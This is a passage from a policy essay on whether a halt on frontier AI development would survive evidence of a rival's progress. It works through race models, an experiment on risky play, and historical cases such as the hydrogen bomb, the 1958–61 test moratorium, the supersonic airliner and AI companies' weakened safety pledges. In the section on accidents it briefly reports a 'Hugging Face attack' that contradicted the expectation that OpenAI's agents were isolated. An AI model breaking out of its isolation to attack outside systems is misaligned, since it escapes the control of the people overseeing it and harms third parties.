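The government needs a rule for acting on this number. A simple one is to resume development if the chance that the rival is close, multiplied by the loss from being second, exceeds the loss from resuming. If those losses are 100 and 40 units, the government resumes when the chance is above 40 per cent.

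| How likely the model would be if the rival were not close | Chance that the rival is close | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | Keep the halt |
| 10% | 40% | Exactly on the threshold |
| 5% | 57% | Resume |

Both groups of officials saw the same model, started from the same 10 per cent estimate and applied the same rule. They disagreed only about how often a rival that was not close would produce such a model. That is largely a technical question, and a team of government experts like the one Fist proposed after R1 could narrow the range of answers before politicians debated it. A model that continued an existing trend, as K3 did, should change the estimate very little.

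Threat inflation pushes officials towards the 5 per cent reading. Unequal blame instead lowers the threshold for resuming, because it makes a leader give more weight to the loss from being second. If that loss doubles to 200 units, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, and the leader resumes even on the calmer reading. A second, independent model with the same probabilities would raise the calmer estimate from 25 to 50 per cent. A minor update to the first model would add little evidence, though it might attract just as many headlines.

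The rule is too simple, partly because it assumes that resuming would prevent the loss. If resuming gave the government only a 50 per cent chance of avoiding it, the benefit would be 50 units instead of 100 and the threshold would rise to 80 per cent. Even the alarmed officials should then keep the halt.

Resuming also brings the danger of the technology itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a government that can either pause completely or race at an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The paper treats the harm of losing to a rival separately, so the two outcomes need not be equally bad. If they were, and there were no other downsides, the threshold in the example would be 15 per cent and both groups would resume. If catastrophe were three times as bad as losing, the threshold would be 45 per cent.

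A state that comes second may lose prestige as well as security. Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, argues that states in a prestige race may invest in different things from states in an arms race, and uses the Space Race as the main case. A government that cares mostly about prestige suffers much of the loss as soon as the world sees the rival's achievement, even if the achievement has little military use.

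### *Racing to the Precipice*

The invented example takes the rival's behaviour as given, although the rival is also deciding how much risk to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled both decisions together. The model rests on four assumptions:

- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
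- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

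Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The leader would like to take full precautions, but the laggard could then win by taking fewer. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the laggard has to lower its own level to just under *s* − *Δ*, which is then its chance of building an AI that works. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore gives up only if *s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, or total safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

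With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If teams that believed the lead was 0.8 learned that it was really 0.2, the chance of disaster would quadruple even though neither team had become more capable.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with cases in which teams know less. For two teams with an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

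| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A higher maximum means that skill matters more than cutting corners, so the danger falls in every column. The danger is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because none can tell whether a small extra risk would win the race. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong team takes risks if another is close behind.

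Knowing rivals' capabilities sometimes lowers the risk of disaster. When maximum capability and enmity are both 0.5, the chance is 78 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if they know everyone's.

#### Objections to the model

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped this assumption and gave the weaker of two states some chance of winning through luck. They call a race *decisive* when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Public knowledge of capabilities made the race more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was high. In their main simulation, the threshold was the point at which a performance lead of 0.1 gave a state roughly a 65 per cent chance of winning, with capabilities ranging up to 1.44. Below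 that threshold, public knowledge was safer because states often discovered that they were far apart and competed less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works and high when a technology is the next version of an existing one. Frontier AI has recently advanced mostly by improving known methods, which suggests that a close rival would be dangerous. But superintelligence might require new ideas, in which case a small lead would matter less.

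Their historical cases also show that secrecy can be dangerous. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without demonstrating them, and the United States, which thought it was far behind, quickly built its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the buildup on the mistaken belief, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, after it had learned it was not behind.

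*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents another model of risky technology races. When rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so its advance increases the danger. Between bitter enemies, a wide gap is more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this research, so a shock that revealed a close rival would not always make the world less safe.

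Precautions may also help a team win. In *ai arms race*, a collection of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter argued that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Armstrong and colleagues say that a fuller version could include uncertain information, different enmities between teams, and decisions that unfold over time. Their model does not let teams stop, although they suggest that teams could agree to move away from the dangerous outcome.

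The model supports opposite policies. In the model, reducing enmity lowers the danger, which favours diplomacy. A larger lead also lowers it, which favours the argument Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024 that the United States should compete hard so that it could "cash in" part of its lead when it needed time for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that he assumed an American government would choose to use its lead for safety, and that China would not go to war to stop it from gaining a monopoly. The leader in the model automatically uses its lead for safety, but a real government might use it to get further ahead.

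#### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

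The researchers had expected players to become more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent rather than 60, but there was no significant difference. The players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. In an analysis they had not planned, Fernández Domingos and Han found that an opponent's unsafe choice in one round nearly doubled the odds that the player would make an unsafe choice in the next.

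The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, being ahead made a player less likely to switch, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The players were also risking their own payoff, not a disaster that would harm everyone. The experiment better supports the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness than the idea that they panic when they are losing. So evidence that a rival had broken a halt might provoke a stronger reaction than evidence that it was merely more capable.

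### Does talk of a race help to create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that talk of a race carries risks separate from those of a real race, including encouraging developers to cut corners. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the story of an American race with China for global dominance largely "a fiction" in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. He says the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

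In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain why such talk could matter even if it were false. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to trust a promise. They think states pursuing superintelligence instead face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it believes the other will. An American politician could then start a race by convincing both countries that China is racing, even if Chinese laboratories had changed nothing.

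They reach this conclusion by accepting the assumptions of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned mainly with survival. On those assumptions, a race could provoke a nuclear-armed rival to attack, make loss of control more likely, and destroy democracy at home by concentrating power. But governments are made up of people who also worry about elections, and a leader who expects more blame for being second than for taking a risk may want to race even when the country would be better off if both sides stopped.

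Defenders of race talk reply to its critics that some threats are real, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted part of this argument from the start. They wrote that the rhetoric also reflected "real shifts in strategy", as companies competed for a limited number of researchers and China announced ambitious goals for global AI leadership. Whatever China intends, its companies are close enough behind US companies to overtake them during a long US halt.

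Part of the dispute is over whether to call AI competition an "arms race." *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the label for the competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon, but agree that it could include an arms race in military AI. A government deciding whether to keep a halt would need to answer narrower questions about whether the rival is approaching the forbidden capability and whether it is keeping its promises. Talk of a race is harmful mainly when officials treat it as the answer to those questions.

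### When the shock is an accident

A safety shock can lead through the same steps to a demand for restraint. Such a shock fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event better than a rival's model does, because he developed the idea from disasters that had already caused harm. The Hugging Face attack contradicted the expectation that OpenAI's agents were isolated, and people could read it either as a warning about losing control of AI or as the result of a badly designed test. In September the leaders of competing companies gave the public a similar cue by supporting calls to pace development.

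Legislators had proposals ready as well. Minval describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, and Senator John Kennedy's similar AI Emergency Button Act, which reached the Senate in September and then stalled. Both would require developers to build in a way to shut down their models. A policy window can evidently close before a bill passes, even when new incidents keep occurring.

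Advocates of restraint can also inflate a threat, and they may have interests of their own, as the charge of regulatory capture implies. As before, officials have to judge how likely the accident would have been if the technology were safe enough to continue. They then have to compare the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the harm it would do, with what would be lost by stopping.

Unlike a rival's advance, an accident at home may also be evidence about the rival's technology. If Chinese and American laboratories use similar methods, an accident gives both governments a reason to slow down, whereas an advance by one side alarms mainly the other. But an accident does not give either government control over models that are already public. Minval reports that the Chinese company Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking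 abilities. Developers then downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times, and within days one of them posted a version without its safeguards. Opponents of restraint could point to such models and ask what an American shutdown switch would achieve.

Officials who fear the rival may also learn less from an accident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who find it unacceptable to fall behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Where officials do take the danger seriously, an accident could protect a halt against a later shock. In the invented example, if an accident raised the loss caused by resuming from 40 to 60 units, the threshold would rise to 60 per cent, and the halt would hold even at the alarmed estimate of 57 per cent.

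## When has a rival's progress ended a commitment to restraint?

The United States resumed nuclear testing in September 1961 because the Soviet Union had given up a shared moratorium. After the Soviet Union unexpectedly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States went on to build the hydrogen bomb, but it had never promised not to. More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened safety pledges with competitors in mind, though neither seems to have been reacting to a single breakthrough. No government in these cases dropped a binding limit because a rival had pulled ahead.

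### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

President Harry Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, the Democrat who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to Truman that the Soviets had done it three years sooner than the government expected.

American physicists had been thinking about a far larger weapon, the "Super", since 1942. A fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released enormous amounts of energy. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, already planned to have a Super by about 1958, according to McMahon. Before the Soviet test, the United States was therefore developing the weapon slowly and had not renounced it.

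Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, wanted to speed up. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) took credit for reopening the question with a memorandum to his colleagues after the Soviet test. The AEC then asked its scientific advisers, a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out effort.

#### The advice not to build

The panel met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present endorsed the effort. They thought a concerted programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they objected that there was no limit to how powerful it could become and that using it would mean killing civilians on a vast scale.

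The members disagreed about how firmly to reject the hydrogen bomb. In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the United States should never build it. They did not think American work on the weapon would deter the Soviet Union, and they thought the United States could retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb to comparable effect with its existing atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country that cheated would need to test its bomb and the United States would probably detect the test.

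The panel wanted the AEC to study ways of producing more fissionable material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was not recommending general restraint in nuclear arms. Like Eisenhower after Sputnik, the government could have satisfied part of the demand for action without building the weapon in dispute.

The AEC's commissioners split three to two. Their memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, which chairman David Lilienthal (1949) sent to Truman, records that he, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed the Super "at this time". Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed.

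Smyth, a physicist, pointed out that the government could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He also advised Truman not to state in advance what would change his mind, because Smyth did not want the American position to depend on a particular Soviet act. Fermi and Rabi's proposal would have made the refusal depend on such an act. A conditional promise gives the rival a reason to reciprocate, but domestic opponents also learn from it what evidence they need to end it.

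#### Pressure from Congress, the military and scientists

McMahon answered the scientists in a long letter to Truman in November. He thought they contradicted themselves by calling the Super uniquely terrible while claiming that ordinary atomic bombs could achieve the same results. By his figures, it would take 143 atomic bombs to destroy the same area as one Super that devastated 1,000 square miles. He estimated the development cost at $200–300 million, less than a sixth of what the wartime atomic bomb project had cost.

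He was also unimpressed by a pledge without inspection, because the United States had insisted since 1946 that only strict controls would make atomic disarmament safe. He doubted that distant instruments could identify a thermonuclear test as reliably as the scientists hoped, and asked what use a warning would be if the Soviets were far ahead by then.

On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's military leaders, wrote in *The United States Military Position* (1949) that a Soviet monopoly of the weapon "would be intolerable". Two days later Strauss argued that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon for moral reasons, and that a Soviet project begun some years earlier might be nearly complete. Outside the government, the physicist Edward Teller had been campaigning for the Super. A history published by Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, lists McMahon,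 Strauss, Dean and the physicist Ernest Lawrence among his supporters.

These documents contain no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was building a Super. McMahon and Strauss inferred it from the Soviet atomic test, from the long-known physics and, in McMahon's case, from the skills of particular Soviet scientists. The test was still relevant because it had just shown that American estimates of Soviet progress were unreliable. McMahon used this against the panel, which had written that it was "by no means certain" the Soviets would have a Super within a decade. His distrust proved justified, as the Soviets tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

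Most of the argument took place in secret. The commissioners expected it to leak, and urged Truman to speak first so that "inflammatory utterances" would not shape the debate. The New York Times ran a long article on the hydrogen bomb on 18 January 1950, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, and Tom Connally, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, came out in favour of it on 29 January. Truman announced his decision two days later, so voters cannot have done much to force it, although he may have expected them to punish a refusal.

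#### Truman's decision

On 31 January 1950, Truman told the AEC to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). The next day Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican on foreign policy, proposed telling the United Nations that the United States would suspend the project as soon as Moscow accepted adequate control. Truman declined to comment, according to a press conference transcript (Truman Library, 1950).

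Formally, the government had decided only to find out whether a hydrogen bomb would work. Some officials worried that even this might commit the country to more. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council review of strategy ordered on the day of the decision, raised the question of whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge later decisions. The programme was bound to do so, because the Atomic Energy Commission had already told Truman that building a bomb was probably the only way to find out whether one would work. A government that wants to know whether a forbidden AI capability is possible could face the same difficulty, since training a model may be the only way to find out.

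Truman rejected the scientists' advice three months after they gave it, and just over four months after he announced the Soviet test. The Soviet Union had broken no promise, since talks on international control had produced no agreement. The case therefore shows how a rival's success can defeat a proposal for restraint, which is easier to defeat than a law or a treaty.

#### What could the Fuchs case have added?

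On 27 January, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, signed a confession in London that he had passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union. He had attended a secret conference on the Super in April 1946. Because Truman announced his decision four days after the confession, accounts often present the spy case as one of the causes of that decision.

The timing makes this unlikely. McMahon, Strauss and the Joint Chiefs had set out the case for the weapon in November without mentioning Fuchs. A memorandum in the Truman Library (1950) shows that on 3 February Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, was still learning basic facts about Fuchs, such as his return to the United States in 1947 for meetings at the AEC. Newspapers were reporting the reaction in Congress by 6 February. One senator on the atomic energy committee said they would have to check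 "if we have any secrets left", according to the Press' *Official U.S. Discussions* (1950). Some officials may have known of the investigation earlier, but that knowledge could at most have strengthened a decision they had nearly reached.

The Fuchs spy case probably had more influence on what came next. The Joint Chiefs requested an all-out effort on 24 February, according to PBS's chronology, and Truman ordered one on 10 March. In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) say that the case "definitely influenced" Truman's order, and they quote Teller, who also thought Fuchs had been important. A second shock can thus turn a cautious programme into a crash programme even if it did little to start the programme.

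But Fuchs had not given the Soviets a working design. Hirsch and Mathews obtained a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. According to Bethe, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated within months of Truman's decision that the Super would need far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed. Ulam and Fermi then found that the reaction probably would not spread through the fuel. Bethe concluded that "every important point" of the 1946 programme had been wrong, so anyone who followed Fuchs's information would have failed too.

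The successful design dates from early 1951, when Ulam and Teller worked out how to use the energy of a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Bethe thought that scientists could have done the discouraging calculations before Truman decided, because the data were already available. Those calculations would have strengthened the case for waiting. They might also have persuaded the government that the Super was impossible, shortly before Ulam and Teller found a way to build a hydrogen bomb.

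Nobody knows whether American restraint would have slowed the Soviet Union. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist most associated with the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken an American refusal to build the bomb for a trick or a sign of weakness. Strauss had predicted much the same. Hirsch and Mathews suspect that the American bomb helped the Soviets, because fallout from its first test in 1952 could have shown them that the fuel had been compressed. Bethe agreed that a competent group could have deduced this. Yuli Khariton, who directed the Soviet weapons laboratory, later denied that his scientists had learned anything useful from the debris.

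### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

The nuclear testing moratorium that began in autumn 1958 was a declared commitment, though short and conditional. In August 1958, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He stressed in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that ending tests was not in itself disarmament. He hoped it would lead to limits on the material for nuclear weapons and other larger agreements.

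Eisenhower soon had an excuse to abandon the test suspension. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and on 7 November his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958) announced that the Soviets were still testing. He considered the United States free of its offer but kept the suspension for the time being, and the Soviets then stopped. Another president might have resumed testing at once, but by waiting, Eisenhower allowed the Soviets to join the suspension a few days late.

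#### A restraint without a promise

Time reported that there was almost no public debate about the moratorium in its first year. Around its anniversary, Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, called for new tests, arguing that the country could not "afford to fall behind". He suggested testing underground. Former president Harry Truman also criticised the moratorium. The Federation of American Scientists replied in *FAS Scores Truman on Testing* (1959) that only a universal ban could keep many other countries from developing nuclear weapons.

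Inside the government, the main problem was verification. In August 1958 Western and Soviet experts agreed on a monitoring system, but they based their judgement of underground tests largely on one explosion (State Department, *Memorandum of Meeting*). American tests that October showed that small underground explosions were harder to detect than the experts had assumed. By December 1959 Harold Brown, a weapons physicist and later secretary of defence, was advising the AEC's chairman that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing (State Department, *Arms Control and Disarmament*).

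On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the US promise not to test nuclear weapons would lapse at the end of the year. He said the United States considered itself "free to resume" tests but would announce any resumption in advance. It then went another 20 months without testing.

Soviet successes in space did not lead Eisenhower or his successor, John F. Kennedy, to resume nuclear testing, but the moratorium had never restricted rockets. Kennedy also resisted direct pressure to resume testing. By the summer of 1961, the Joint Chiefs and many members of Congress wanted to resume, partly because they suspected the Soviets of testing secretly underground. A Gallup poll in July found that the public favoured resuming by about two to one. But a panel of scientists under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky advised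 Kennedy that there was no urgent technical need, and he waited.

#### The Soviet Union tests again

The Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, which ended Kennedy's wait within days:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August 1961 | The Soviet Union announces that it will resume testing |
| 1 September | It explodes the first bomb of the new series |
| 3 September | Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, propose a ban on tests in the atmosphere, without inspectors |
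| 5 September | Kennedy orders underground tests |
| 15 September | The United States carries out its first |
| 30 October | The Soviet Union explodes a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested |
| 2 March 1962 | Kennedy announces atmospheric tests for late April unless the Soviets sign a test ban |
| 25 April 1962 | The United States resumes atmospheric tests |

There was already pressure to resume testing before the Soviet announcement, and a majority of the public favoured it. The announcement removed Kennedy's main reason for refusing, which was that the Soviets had stopped too. Military need seems to have mattered less at first. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger recalled in *A Thousand Days* (1965) that the president defended the decision to Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, by listing recent Soviet successes and provocations. Kennedy felt he had to respond.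 This is one aide's memory of a private conversation, but it is consistent with how quickly Kennedy ordered new tests. The United States can have learned little from the Soviet tests in the four days before his order.

Atmospheric tests took nearly eight months to resume. They needed more preparation, especially a site in the Pacific, and in November Kennedy said that he would not hold them for psychological or political reasons. They also spread radioactive fallout over people in many countries, including the United States, whereas well-contained underground tests did not. Over the winter, his advisers studied what the Soviets had gained from dozens of explosions. Kennedy concluded that he could not safely let the Soviets keep those gains if they went on testing, but by March he was offering to call off the American series in return for a treaty.

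Restraint on underground testing lasted two weeks after the shock, and restraint on atmospheric testing lasted until the following spring. One likely reason for the difference is that atmospheric tests would harm the public. AI training would resemble an underground test in this respect, because it takes place inside data centres and its dangers are hard to see. If so, public fear would protect a halt on AI training less than it protected the limit on atmospheric tests, unless a serious accident had made the danger obvious.

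The Soviet resumption of testing was closer to a breach than to a technological advance. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had promised in 1959 not to test unless a Western country tested first. France, an American ally, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and Moscow used the French tests and the crisis over Berlin to justify its own. Both superpowers had been refraining from tests, but they had signed no agreement and the United States had declared itself free to test, so either could resume without violating a treaty.

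This makes 1961 a better guide to how a leader would react to cheating under an AI halt than to a rival's lawful progress outside one. If another member secretly trained a forbidden model, a leader who had resisted military advisers and polls for months might give in within a few days.

#### From the moratorium to the 1963 treaty

Efforts to limit testing continued after the breakdown. Both countries carried out large numbers of tests in 1962, and that October they came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in mid-July and finished a treaty in less than two weeks.

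The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not cover underground tests because the parties had never agreed on how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept on its territory. The banned tests were easier to detect from outside a country's borders, so the treaty did not need inspectors.

In September 1963, polls put public support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty at about 80 per cent, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, with safeguards for the military attached. Two years earlier, most Americans had wanted to resume testing. The polls are not directly comparable, because the questions differed and the treaty still allowed underground tests. Even so, public opinion when the testing moratorium broke down was a poor guide to whether Americans would later accept a mutual limit.

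The treaty reduced radioactive fallout much more than it slowed weapons development. Both countries held most of their nuclear tests after 1963, underground. The moratorium was replaced by a narrower limit that each side could check and that addressed the harm the public feared most, while leaving both countries largely free to continue competing militarily.

### AI companies' own pledges

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their safety policies while competing with several American companies as well as with Chinese ones.

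#### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated on 15 April, sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and protects against them. In the update OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By OpenAI's own account, it would first do four things:

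- confirm rigorously that the level of risk had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The clause applies when a rival is careless, not simply when it has a better model. A competitor that released a more capable system with equally strong safeguards would give OpenAI no reason to lower its own. The trigger is therefore more like the Soviet Union's resumption of nuclear testing in 1961 than its first atomic bomb test in 1949, although a rival that never adopted such safeguards breaks no promise by omitting them. Open-weight models could often meet the condition, since users can download them and remove their safeguards.

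The argument for such a clause is that a careful company prevents less harm by withholding a dangerous ability once it is freely available from a competitor. Safeguards cost money and put off customers, and a company that loses its position may have less influence over the industry. The clause also commits OpenAI to announcing an adjustment, which is better than relaxing its safeguards quietly.

The objection is that several companies with similar clauses could lower their standards in steps. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards scored 10 on a hypothetical scale and a rival released a model whose safeguards scored 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective. If another company later released a model that scored 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether each step met it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism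 of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

There is no good evidence that R1 caused the clause, though R1 may have made it seem more urgent. OpenAI updated the framework less than three months after R1 alarmed Washington, but the clause names no company and concerns a future event, so OpenAI was preparing for a rival's release rather than responding to a particular one. The Decoder noted that the update came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. If those reports were right, competition had been shortening reviews since before R1 existed.

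OpenAI still uses this framework alongside a newer one for models covered by the European Union's AI Act, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI may relax one of its own rules if a rival is careless, but the rival's carelessness does not in itself remove a legal duty.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Since September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relied instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

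No obvious shock preceded this change. R1 had been out for 13 months, and Kimi K3 was still five months away. The October 2024 version of the policy already included a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Steady competition explains this sequence better than a sudden event does. Anthropic's leaders made the change without demands from voters or Congress.

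The new condition follows the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions without falling behind. A company that is level with its rivals makes the world little safer by stopping alone, because the others will soon build the same thing. But a pledge that applies only to a clear leader offers the least protection when the race is closest, which is when the model predicts the most danger.

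The condition also depends on what counts as a significant lead. Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026, for example, but its advantage may be only a few weeks. A company decides for itself whether its lead is large enough and has a commercial reason to say it is not. Competitors could more easily hold it to a shared pledge with an agreed measure, similar to the coordination Amodei proposed in September.

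Anthropic no longer had an unconditional promise to pause when K3 appeared in the summer of 2026, so its conduct after that release cannot show whether such a promise would have survived.

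## When has restraint held although a rival moved ahead?

The United States has several times kept limits on a technology while another country pressed ahead with it. Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, although British, French and Soviet prototypes were already flying. The government did not restart its biological weapons program after signs that the Soviet Union was still making such weapons, or resume nuclear testing after India, Pakistan and North Korea tested bombs. President George W. Bush kept a limit on federal money for embryonic stem cell research while South Korea appeared to be well ahead. In most of these cases, restraint did less harm than Truman expected it to do when he decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and the foreign leads in supersonic airliners and stem cells turned out to be worth little.

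### The supersonic airliner, 1963–71

The American supersonic airliner began as an answer to Concorde, which Britain and France were building together. Pan American had announced options on six Concordes, and in June 1963 President Kennedy asked the country to pay for a faster aircraft and so keep its lead. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a case history that dates from the 1970s, likens this to the arms race. Officials seem to have known that the aircraft was premature, but they saw no way out of international competition. The research institute that supplied Kennedy's market estimates had found "no economic justification" for the programme.

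Kennedy named three dangers that might justify stopping. The technology might fail, the aircraft might not be profitable, or the public might not tolerate the sonic boom, the explosive noise heard on the ground when an aircraft flies faster than sound. All three happened. Boeing could not make its movable wing work, and the planned weight rose from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, which increased the expected boom. In a 1964 trial, the government subjected Oklahoma City to eight weaker booms a day for five months, and more than 15,000 people complained.

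When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he ordered two reviews of the American supersonic airliner programme. A government panel found that the foreign threat behind the programme "was not materializing", since Concorde was noisy and would be expensive to run. A second group, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, advised ending the contracts. Nixon kept the reports confidential and went ahead despite the evidence that Concorde was a weak rival, because he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport".

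It fared worse in public. William Shurcliff, a scientist, had founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. He worked on the campaign in the evenings, and the league grew to about 4,000 members. Garwin testified that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, opposed the subsidy. Environmentalists made it an issue in the 1970 elections, and senators who had voted for the money had to defend their votes to the public.

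Congress approved funding for the U.S. supersonic project by large margins in 1969, but the Senate rejected it by 52 votes to 41 in December 1970. The House also rejected it in March 1971, by 218 to 204 according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*, and the Senate confirmed the decision on 24 March by 51 to 46.

Nixon kept lobbying for the project, and Time's *How the SST Died* describes him telephoning a wavering Republican senator before the vote. That morning he also met Senator Harry Byrd, and their topics included competition with the Soviet Union and France, national defence and American prestige, according to the Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log*. After the vote, Nixon's *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (1971) called the result a "severe blow" to the workers and to American leadership in aerospace.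 The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reported that an attempt to revive the project in May lost by 58 to 37, a wider margin than in March.

The government had already spent nearly a billion dollars, and HistoryLink puts the layoffs that followed the decision at 7,500. But the programme needed new money from both chambers, so either could end it by refusing. The voters whose taxes paid for the aircraft would also have heard its noise, while a British, French or Soviet lead threatened only trade and prestige. Nixon also mentioned defence, but the argument was weak because his own reviewers had found that the military already had supersonic technology.

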